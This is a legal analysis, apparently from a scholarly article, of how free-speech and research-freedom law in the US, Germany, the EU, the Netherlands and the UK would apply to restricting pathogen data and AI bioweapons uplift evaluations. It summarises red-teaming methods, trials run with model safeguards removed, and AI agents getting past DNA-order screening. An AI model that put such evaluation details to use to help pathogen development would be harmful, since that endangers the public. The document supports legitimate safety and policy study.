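The government's best argument for calling this a conduct rule is that the rule treats the data as an ingredient. A developer trains a model on millions of measurements that no person reads, so limiting the supply of data might resemble limiting the supply of a chemical. The Third Circuit's decision on printable guns would support this argument because it allowed judges to consider what digital files are for.

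But scientists read much of the same data. A developer can train a model on a table showing how each mutation affects transmission between ferrets, and a health agency can use the same table to recognise a dangerous strain. The proposed rule would stop the author from giving the table freely to either. The rule would apply or not depending on what the table revealed about the virus, and the government would restrict the table because of what a reader or a model might learn from it. A duty to withhold the data would therefore regulate speech, and it would be content-based because it covers only certain subjects. Although the rule's stated purpose concerns AI, it would apply even if the reader had no means of training a model.

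A law that controlled only training would look more like a conduct rule. It could let scientists publish BDL-4 data but require a licence to train a model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict access to the data itself, because computing power and software are widely available and officials could not easily detect everyone who trained a model on published data. This is a serious practical objection to the narrower law, and it is also why the broader one has to restrict communication.

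A scientist would need a classification decision before releasing data, so the system might also be a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing scheme to include a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, with the burden on the censor to go to court and prove its case. Bloomfield and colleagues propose fixed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body, which would address some of these concerns, but the scientist would have to bring the appeal. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by letting her publish unless the Board obtained a court order within a short period.

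Strict scrutiny would probably produce different results for different data levels. A requirement to withhold BDL-4 data might survive if Congress limited it to a few virus families and had evidence that the data gave models a specific dangerous ability. The proposal is easier to defend because it covers only new data and lets qualified scientists continue their work. Mandatory controls on BDL-1 data would be much harder to justify, because that level includes ordinary sequences from a vast range of viruses, many of which cannot infect people. A download limit burdens speech less than a ban, but the government would still need evidence that the data contributed to a dangerous ability.

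That evidence is thin so far. The published experiments show that viral data improves performance on prediction tasks, but not that a model can design a working pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their categories as hypotheses to test, and acknowledge that some models predict how fit a virus is from its sequence alone. If models can do this well enough, restricting the laboratory measurements at the higher levels would accomplish less than the proposal assumes.

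Whether the rules would restrict individual papers would depend on their definitions, as the 2012 bird-flu papers show. Their mutation lists linked changes in a virus to easier spread between ferrets, so the lists would seem to fit BDL-4. Yet a handful of mutations might add almost nothing to a model that needs thousands of examples, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to specify quantities as well as types of data. A high threshold would apply mainly to large datasets and exempt most individual papers, while a low one would have the Board censoring virology papers.

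The government would have more freedom to restrict access if it ran the database and scientists chose to deposit their data there. *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999) concerned a law limiting who could get arrested people's addresses from the police. The Supreme Court treated the law as a decision about access to the government's own information and rejected a facial challenge. Under that reasoning, an agency could require users of its pathogen database to prove their identity, but it could not rely on the case to stop a scientist who deposited data from posting her own copy on a university website.

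## A bioweapons uplift evaluation, step by step

Almost all of these rules can apply to a single research project. The university team in the running example wants to know whether a commercial model could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. Its work would move from writing to laboratory work and back to writing within a few months, so a court would do better to consider the steps one at a time, starting with what evaluators do.

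### How evaluators measure uplift

Developers and the outside specialists they hire usually combine several kinds of tests. In its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists virology tasks, two uplift trials, expert red-teaming, and more red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest test to run. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why experiments went wrong and how to fix them. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, but novices using models scored only 28 per cent, perhaps partly because they had older models. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a novice.

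Novices still gain a good deal on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and programming and agent tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

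In an expert conversation, a specialist questions the model at length about designing or producing a weapon and judges whether its answers would make an attacker more skilful. In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model software tools and a multi-step job, such as designing a DNA sequence and drafting laboratory instructions to match. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and at getting past the software that screens DNA orders. These tasks run on a computer, and nobody makes anything unless the evaluator connects the agent to a real supplier.

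Other evaluators ask people to write an attack plan, some with a model and some without, and have experts grade the results. In a 2025 trial of this kind, Anthropic removed the model's safeguards and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study by Amazon and a consultancy. The researchers gave each participant an invented attacker's life story and motives, and assigned a weapon and target for the plan. Some participants planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, so the researchers could separate help with starting a plan from help with improving one. They confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

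In laboratory tests, evaluators use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. They may ask the model to engineer it, or they may watch novices work with it. This protects everyone involved, but success with an easy organism does not prove that the same person could manage a dangerous one.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 people could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

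The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance beyond safety and software training. They attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in virus. The researchers counted participants as completing the core sequence of tasks if they grew cells, assembled the right DNA and produced the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to mean anything. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

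Because so few people finished, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a model hindering novices somewhat or more than doubling their chances. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

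A later reanalysis makes the result look less reassuring. The original figures suggested that 56 people with access to models had chosen the right DNA fragments and that most of them then failed at the lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models had apparently stopped many of the others before their manual skill mattered. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

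No one has yet shown that better advice produces better laboratory work, because no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, a rival model. Novices using Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trial covered one pathogen. The company says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

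Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that making a weapon requires many steps to succeed in a row. Seven steps with even odds give less than a 1 per cent chance of overall success. But small gains also multiply, so if a model made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 8 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the 1.4 figure, which is very uncertain, is correct. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

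### What this evidence can justify

A company may restrict its own model on suspicion. In 2025, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Under strict scrutiny, a government needs much stronger evidence to restrict speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with studies that linked such games to aggression. The Supreme Court found the link weak and wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice", because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

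The laboratory trial is ambiguous in just this way, so its effect in court depends on who has to prove what:

- Under rational-basis review, it barely matters. The challenger cannot rule out every conceivable danger with a trial that might have missed a large effect.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could combine the better progress of people with models and their large gains on computer tasks into the kind of reasonable inference that the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok*.
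- Under strict scrutiny, a null result from old models is poor support for a broad ban. The state would do better to invoke the deference to security judgements in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and to present newer evidence about the particular ability it fears.

The state also needs evidence about the activity it wants to restrict. The trial measured how much models help novices, which is relevant to a law on releasing models or on their safeguards. To justify a law against testing, the state would need evidence that tests cause harm. The trial provides a little of that evidence, because 95 of its 153 participants learned to keep human cells alive and nine completed the core sequence. But the internet-only group learned many of the same skills, and universities teach them to undergraduates.

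### The biological-weapons statute

Section 175 of the federal criminal code already makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013). It also covers attempting, threatening or conspiring to do so, and knowingly helping a foreign state or any organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

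A second offence requires no plan to use anything as a weapon. Under the text on GovInfo, a person can go to prison for ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". A virologist with a few vials that her project requires has a clear justification, while a hobbyist with a freezer full of the same agent may not. A genuine research purpose does not excuse the virologist from the separate duty to register under the select-agent rules.

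The exemption protects researchers from conviction better than it protects them from investigation. In 2004, federal agents found laboratory equipment and bacteria in the home of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used them in exhibitions about biotechnology. They investigated him under the biological-weapons law, but a grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria. A judge dismissed the charges four years later.

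The rule for smallpox is stricter. Only people acting under the authority of the health secretary may make or possess the virus, and anyone else who does so faces at least 25 years in prison. A good research purpose is no defence, which is another reason for evaluators to use a harmless substitute.

#### Can a plan be a weapon?

Section 175 covers physical objects. The U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) defined a biological agent as a micro-organism, virus or infectious substance that can cause harm, and a delivery system as either equipment designed to spread an agent or a living carrier. Congress has since widened the definition of an agent to include synthesised components, but it still does not cover text on a screen. A chatbot that gives instructions is not a delivery system either.

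A prosecutor could answer that "develops" covers earlier work. A drug company says it is developing a medicine while the molecule exists only on a computer, so perhaps someone who gets a model to design a pathogen is developing one. The argument has some force for a detailed genetic design, but less for a general plan to buy equipment and grow a culture. Even then, the design must be "for use as a weapon," which the statute defines to exclude protective purposes and bona fide research. Congress also declared in the 1990 Act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

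*Bond v. United States* (2014) suggests that judges would resist the broader reading. A woman spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox, and prosecutors charged her under the companion law on chemical weapons. The Supreme Court refused to apply that law to an ordinary local assault, partly because people wouldn't normally say she had used a chemical weapon. Saying that a researcher with a printout possesses a biological weapon would be at least as odd.

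Getting a plan from a model can still be part of a crime. Federal courts generally convict someone of an attempt if he intends to commit the offence and takes a substantial step towards it. A man who asks a model for instructions, intends to follow them and then buys the equipment has probably taken that step, and prosecutors can use his chat history to prove his intent. If he passes the plan to a group that he knows is building a weapon, he has knowingly assisted it. The government can also ask a civil court for an injunction against "preparation", which may let it intervene earlier. In each case the law reaches the words because they are connected with a physical weapon, so most free-speech defences would fail under *Giboney*, the case about the ice pedlars' picket.

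An evaluator lacks that intent, but her records might not make this obvious. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote as invented extremists planning mass murder, and a page from such a file would look incriminating on its own. A written protocol, a registration filed beforehand and approval from an ethics board would show why it was written. Hong and colleagues had all three, and an advisory board with security experts also cleared their paper for publication.

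The analysis changes if an AI agent does more than write. Suppose a tester gives an agent a credit card, the agent uses it to order DNA for a dangerous virus, and the DNA arrives at her office. She now has to justify possessing it. A bona fide purpose might be enough, but she would struggle to show that she needed real DNA if she could have used a dummy supplier.

### The six stages

The table assumes that the team has no criminal purpose, uses a harmless organism and has no classified material. "Likely scrutiny" means the standard of review a court would probably apply to a restriction on each stage.

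| Stage | Rule most likely to apply | Better classification | Likely scrutiny | Strongest contrary argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | The ban on teaching weapon-making, if the author intends or knows of a planned attack | Speech | Strict, if the rule targets the subject | A detailed answer key can work as a manual |
| Querying the model | The developer's terms and computer-access law | Gathering information, by using someone else's machine | Rational basis for access law; probably strict for a ban on asking about pathogens | A prompt operates a machine, so the state may regulate what it makes the machine do |
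| Storing answers | Export law, if foreign staff can open the files | Possession of text; security measures are closer to conduct | Intermediate for secure storage; strict for a ban on keeping the text | A thief could use a stolen protocol without the team ever publishing it |
| Running the trial | Laboratory safety rules and ethics review | Conduct, apart from interviews and note-taking | Rational basis | The state may be preventing the experiment to prevent the finding |
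| Briefing a foreign colleague | The deemed-export rule | Speech | Unsettled: intermediate, or the demanding review in *Humanitarian Law Project* | The rule controls the transfer of know-how abroad, whatever opinion the speaker holds |
| Publishing | A publication clause in a grant, or a court order | Speech | Strict, with a heavy presumption against a prior restraint | A pandemic cannot be undone, while a paper can wait |

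Querying is the step whose legal status is least certain. In *Corley*, the DVD case, the Second Circuit treated code as speech even though it instructs a computer, but let the government regulate what the code makes the computer do. No appeals court appears to have decided how that reasoning applies to a question typed into a chatbot. The team's better argument is that a ban on asking about one subject is a ban on learning about it, whether a person or a machine answers.

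Storage usually gets less attention than publication, though a well-run evaluation may leave its most dangerous text on a server. *Stanley* protected the possession of obscene films at home, but it may not protect a team that stores dangerous information, because the Supreme Court added in a footnote that the government may have compelling reasons to punish possession of some materials that could injure the country. A rule requiring encryption and a record of who opens the files would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The rule would apply because of what the files contain, which is an argument for stricter review, but the team could still keep, study and discuss them. A duty to destroy every answer would be harder to defend, because other scientists could no longer check whether the team had graded the answers correctly.

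Whether a restriction on the bench trial regulates conduct or speech also depends on the details. A rule that stops novices from handling cultures regulates conduct, even if it delays a paper. A rule that bars them from handling the same cultures only when an AI model is advising them looks more like a restriction on speech, because the hazard at the bench is similar and only the advice has changed. The state could reply that a model makes the training more effective, and the results on growing cells modestly support that.

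### Three possible laws

#### A ban on all such tests

The hypothetical ban on testing whether a model helps untrained people produce a listed pathogen would apply to both the laboratory trial and the knowledge questions. A court would probably uphold the ban for the trial, but could strike it down for the questions if the court treated questioning a model as speech or information gathering.

The ban would also fit poorly with existing policy. A federal body takes part in biological red-teaming, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a state forbade the tests, a company could still release the model, but neither the company nor the public would know how much it helped beginners. The legislature would be free to make that mistake under rational-basis review, but under any stricter standard the state would have to explain how not knowing what a model can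 do protects people from someone who is already using it.

Its best answer is that tests train novices and leave behind a file of working instructions. An exemption for developers' own staff would weaken that argument, because their files would be just as dangerous, and it would leave companies as the only evaluators of their own products.

#### A licence for testers

In a related proposal, the Belfer Center wants the government to license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on the most advanced models. Such a licence gives an auditor authority over a developer. It need not stop an unlicensed professor from questioning a public chatbot, and a law that lets her do so raises few free-speech problems.

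A law that required everyone to get a licence before testing would have to pass constitutional review separately for each stage. The state could require a licence for handling dangerous cultures, but a licence to ask questions would look like a prior restraint. Under *Chiles*, the counselling case, the state could not avoid that problem by calling testing a profession.

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing newsletters. The Supreme Court read the licensing statute to exclude him because he gave every reader the same advice and did not manage a particular client's money. By analogy, a state might more easily license consultants who certify a model for a paying developer than independent researchers who test it and publish what they find.

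The licensing procedure would also matter. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large events in parks. Because the permit did not depend on what anyone planned to say, the city did not need the special safeguards required of film censors, but it did need clear standards and court review. A licence required only for tests about pathogens does depend on subject matter, so a challenger would argue that the stricter safeguards apply. Clear standards would be needed in either case, because an official who could refuse anyone thought "unsuitable" could keep out the developers' critics.

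An optional licence would avoid most of this. The government could offer approved testers legal protection, and developers could give them versions of a model with the filters off. Anyone else could still test the public version. The state would be granting a privilege, although it could not withdraw it over a tester's unwelcome conclusions.

#### A ban on reporting alarming results

A law that punished only reports of high uplift would leave every experiment legal. It would also be the easiest of the three to strike down, because it discriminates by viewpoint.

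The 2025 trial shows how badly such a law would work. Its abstract contains both a reassuring main result and a mildly worrying pooled estimate, and a cautious author would have to delete the estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues could face a fine for examining the same participants and concluding that newer models might help more. Developers would have difficulties too. In June 2026, Anthropic described the help that Claude Sonnet 5 gives to would-be weapon makers as limited, but attached a statement of uncertainty that it might have had to drop under such a law.

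The state could argue that attackers can use an alarming score to choose a model. That risk is real, but attackers can try several models themselves, and the developer can use the same score to see which model to fix. The state could remove the viewpoint discrimination by banning reports of *all* results. That would silence more people, and the law would still be content-based, so strict scrutiny would still apply under the *Chiles* majority's general rule.

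A narrower law could restrict publishing a model's working instructions for making a listed pathogen, but not the model's score. It would still restrict speech, but not based on viewpoint, because it would apply equally to a team that found the model alarming and one that published the instructions to show they were useless.

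## Legal systems that protect research as such

To protect its laboratory trial, an American team has to persuade a judge that growing cultures is a kind of speech, or that a ban on it is a disguised ban on speech. A German team can skip that argument because Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares science and research free, separately from the freedom of opinion in Article 5(1). The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a United Nations treaty also explicitly mention research. Under all three, lawyers can move quickly to whether the state has a good enough reason to interfere.

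### Freedom of science in Germany

In a 1973 case about how universities are run, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defined science as any activity that, in content and form, is a serious and systematic attempt to find the truth. The right to scientific freedom covers the search for knowledge as well as its interpretation and communication, so it protects an experiment even if the researcher works alone and has no audience or message.

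In 1994 the court applied this definition to a book that denied Germany's guilt for the Second World War. It held that research can be one-sided or mistaken and still be science, but that work which systematically ignores contrary evidence is not. A randomised uplift trial would easily qualify, but getting a recipe out of a chatbot for fun probably would not. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (2014) argues for including an ethical element in the definition, based on the value of an unbiased search for truth. A demanding definition is dangerous because a government could try to use it to exclude risky work from protection without having to justify the restriction.

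Article 5(3) contains no list of permitted limits, so a law may restrict research only to protect something else in the constitution, such as life, health or property. Before parliament added animal welfare to the Basic Law in 2002, for example, officials had trouble using it to justify refusing permission for an animal experiment.

If there is such a conflict, the court applies a *proportionality* test. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim and help to achieve it. There must be no milder measure that would be equally effective, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit.

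The Federal Constitutional Court applied this test to genetically modified crops in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010). A federal law required anyone who released such organisms, including scientists running field trials, to report the site to a partly public register. It also required people handling approved organisms to take precautions and made growers liable to neighbours whose land the organisms affected. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt argued that the liability rules could make field trials nearly impossible.

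The court agreed that the precautions interfered with scientists' freedom to choose their questions and methods and to carry out their projects, but it upheld every challenged provision. The law protected health, property and the environment, and scientists had not settled the long-term effects of genetic engineering. The judges saw that uncertainty as a reason for the legislature to take special care, and they gave the legislature broad discretion. Seven months later, in the video-game case *Brown*, the US Supreme Court treated uncertainty as a reason to rule against the state.

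The register also made it easier for vandals to find the fields. The court accepted this risk because the public part of the register left out growers' names and addresses, and because it thought the police should deal with vandals. Scientists had a constitutional right in this case, but it gained them little beyond a requirement that the state justify its actions.

#### Biosecurity review

Dual-use research is a harder case because the danger may come from what readers learn. In *Biosecurity* (2014), the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a national code of conduct and some legally binding rules. It also wanted funders to support dual-use research of concern only after a new commission had approved the project.

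About ten German projects a year would fall into that category, according to an account of the plan published by Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering. The account therefore described prior review as a proportionate burden. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, disagreed that legislation was needed and published a code for self-regulation in June 2014.

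The figure of ten shows that review would place very little burden on German science as a whole, but a team whose project the commission rejects might lose the experiment entirely. A court would have to consider how often the commission refused approval and whether applicants could appeal, as well as how many forms researchers had to fill in.

### The EU Charter and the right to science

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter, scientific research is "free of constraint" and governments must respect academic freedom. Freedom of expression has its own article, but the Charter's official explanations derive Article 13 mainly from freedom of thought and expression. They also allow the limits that the European Convention on Human Rights permits on expression, including those for national security, public safety and health.

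Article 13 rests on much the same idea as Robertson's and Ram's theories, but a European scientist does not have to prove that her experiment will lead to speech. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The court said academic freedom includes the freedom to conduct research and to spread the results.

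Any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Charter binds national governments only when they apply EU law, so it would cover an export licence required under an EU regulation, but perhaps not a purely national ban on a laboratory technique.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers more countries. Under Article 15, states undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and recognize everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2020 that this freedom includes choosing research aims and methods and sharing data. It added that limits must be proportionate.

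A team running uplift evaluations could invoke both halves of Article 15, since the public benefits from knowing which AI models are dangerous. A government could answer that the public also benefits from protection against misuse. The committee's interpretation does not bind courts. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, so an American team could not enforce it at home.

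### The export licence for Ron Fouchier's manuscript

In March 2012 the Dutch government told parliament that anyone who sent the H5N1 virus, or detailed information about it, outside the EU needed an export licence. Fouchier wanted to submit his ferret paper to *Science*, an American journal. The government treated this as an export because a 2009 EU regulation listed highly pathogenic bird flu and covered technology for producing it. No European government had demanded such a licence for a scientific manuscript before (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). Exporting without one could have brought up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

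New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that Fouchier applied for the licence on 24 April, while maintaining that his work was exempt basic science. Three days later Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible, granted it. His ministry said he had weighed the freedom to do and publish research against health and safety.

#### The 2013 ruling

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. It relied on the regulation's exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". The regulation defined basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said that he wanted to understand how H5N1 could spread between mammals and that his methods were already well known.

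On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to stop weapons from spreading. The court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. It also found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the necessary genetic changes, and that *Science* wanting to publish the paper was one sign of this.

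The court was right that an export control would be largely voluntary if each exporter could classify his own work. But its idea of a practical goal is too broad. Almost every experimenter tries to make something happen, so very little laboratory work would count as basic research if the immediate task determined the classification. Fouchier made the virus airborne to learn which mutations allowed it.

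The public-domain exemption was no easier to use. Journals publish new findings, which are not yet public when submitted, so a paper worth publishing will rarely qualify. American export rules avoid this problem by letting an author send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign editor.

#### The appeal and what it left undecided

In 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence and so no longer had a legal interest in the case. The court did not decide whether his work was basic research. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government still believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. That overstates the result, because the appeal had removed the only judgment that supported the approach.

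The case produced no binding ruling on whether making a flu virus more transmissible is basic research. It also did not settle whether requiring a licence for a manuscript is compatible with Article 13, or with the Dutch constitution's rule that nobody needs prior permission to publish in print. A scientist who complies and gets a licence may be unable to challenge the requirement afterwards. To get a ruling, someone might have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

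Enemark also criticises the regulation for letting officials only refuse the export or allow full publication. The government's letter to parliament had mentioned other options, including releasing the full paper to a limited group. He proposes a permit for *targeted export*. After peer review, the author would list foreign experts who needed the findings, and the government would let her send them the paper. The government would then share the findings with all states that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

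That would burden science less than a complete refusal, but it would still keep the paper from everyone else. It might also fail to keep the findings secret, because Fouchier had estimated that he could have shared them with perhaps 1,000 experts, any of whom could have passed the paper on.

### Which exemptions would cover a company?

The EU replaced its export regulation in 2021 but kept the exemption for basic research, with the same definition. Other European and British laws also make room for research. They protect different things, which matters for a company that wants to measure whether its model helps novices make a pathogen:

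| Law | What it exempts or protects | Would it cover the company's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | AI models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Not for a commercial model, but perhaps for a copy retrained only for the test |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions | Yes before release; no once the model is on sale |
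| EU dual-use regulation | Basic scientific research and public information | Probably not, because the aim is practical and the results are often confidential |
| UK Export Control Act 2002, section 8 | Communicating information "in the ordinary course of scientific research" | Possibly when sharing results, but not for the trial itself |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Academic research, as an excuse for possessing information useful to terrorists | Uncertain; the company might have to prove some other reasonable excuse |

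Article 2(8) of the AI Act fits companies best, but its effect is limited. It exempts developers from the Act's duties during early testing but gives them no right to test that they could assert against another law. Article 55 even requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A university team that questions a public chatbot barely needs the exemption, since the Act does not forbid this.

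The export regulation is more likely to cause trouble. Suppose a company in Paris runs the evaluation to decide which safeguards its model needs. On the Haarlem court's reasoning, the work would not be basic research because its aim is practical. The company may need a licence to email the model's detailed answers about a listed virus to colleagues in California. It could usually discuss them with a Canadian employee in the Paris office, because the EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. The EU does restrict technical assistance to visiting foreigners in some cases linked to weapons.

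Section 8 of the British Export Control Act sets a proportionality test instead of an ordinary exemption. A minister may not make an export-control order that restricts scientific communication unless the interference is necessary, and no greater than necessary. The section does not mention universities, so a company's scientists could rely on it too, although a confidential exchange between a developer and its contractor may not be the "ordinary course" of science. The minister judges what is necessary, and a researcher who disagrees would have to ask a court to review that judgment.

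Section 58 of the Terrorism Act could apply even to research that nobody shares. Possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist can bring up to 15 years in prison, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. In 2019 Parliament specified that academic research is a reasonable excuse. A professor who stores a model's answers about anthrax can cite that provision, but a company's red-teamer doing the same work has to argue that testing safeguards is an equally good excuse. It should be, but she has less legal certainty than the professor.

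### One ban under two tests

Suppose the German parliament copied the hypothetical ban on testing whether an AI model helps untrained people produce a listed pathogen. An American judge would consider the parts of the project separately, probably applying lenient review to the laboratory trial and perhaps strict scrutiny to the questions. A German judge could treat both as parts of one protected search for knowledge.

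The state would easily show a legitimate aim, since a biological attack threatens life and health, and it could probably show that the ban might help. It would find it harder to explain why milder measures, such as screening the participants and requiring secure storage, would not be enough, especially if the team only questioned a model at a desk.

In the final step of proportionality review, the judge would weigh the remaining danger against what society loses by not knowing what the model can do. An American court applying rational-basis review need not consider that loss. Proportionality also removes a reason for the state to disguise its motive. Officials who fear what readers will do with the findings can say so, because preventing an attack protects life just as preventing a laboratory leak does. Under Ram's test, that admission would make the ban presumptively invalid.

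But proportionality gives a judge no way to measure how likely an attack is or how much a finding is worth. Enemark criticises the Dutch decision on Fouchier's licence on these grounds. Officials had no reliable figures for the risks and benefits of publication and no common scale for comparing security with public health, so they had to rely on experts' subjective opinions. A German judge reading the 2025 laboratory trial would face the same wide range of possible effects as an American one and, given the 2010 ruling, might leave the choice to parliament.

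Legal systems that protect research can also face classification problems. In the 2010 case, the court said that experimental research at universities was protected "in any event", but it left aside rules that apply only to commercial activity. A company's evaluation is both a serious attempt to find something out and a step in bringing a product to market. Its lawyers might have to argue about whether the evaluation was science, much as American lawyers argue about whether it was speech.

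Protecting research by name doesn't rule out complete bans, either. Since 1991 German criminal law has forbidden scientists to create human embryos for research, with penalties of up to three years in prison, and the ban stands despite the freedom of science in Article 5(3). Supporters argue that the experiment itself harms the embryo's life and dignity. A government defending a ban on uplift tests would have to rely on a less direct harm, because a test would lead to harm only if someone used what it revealed.
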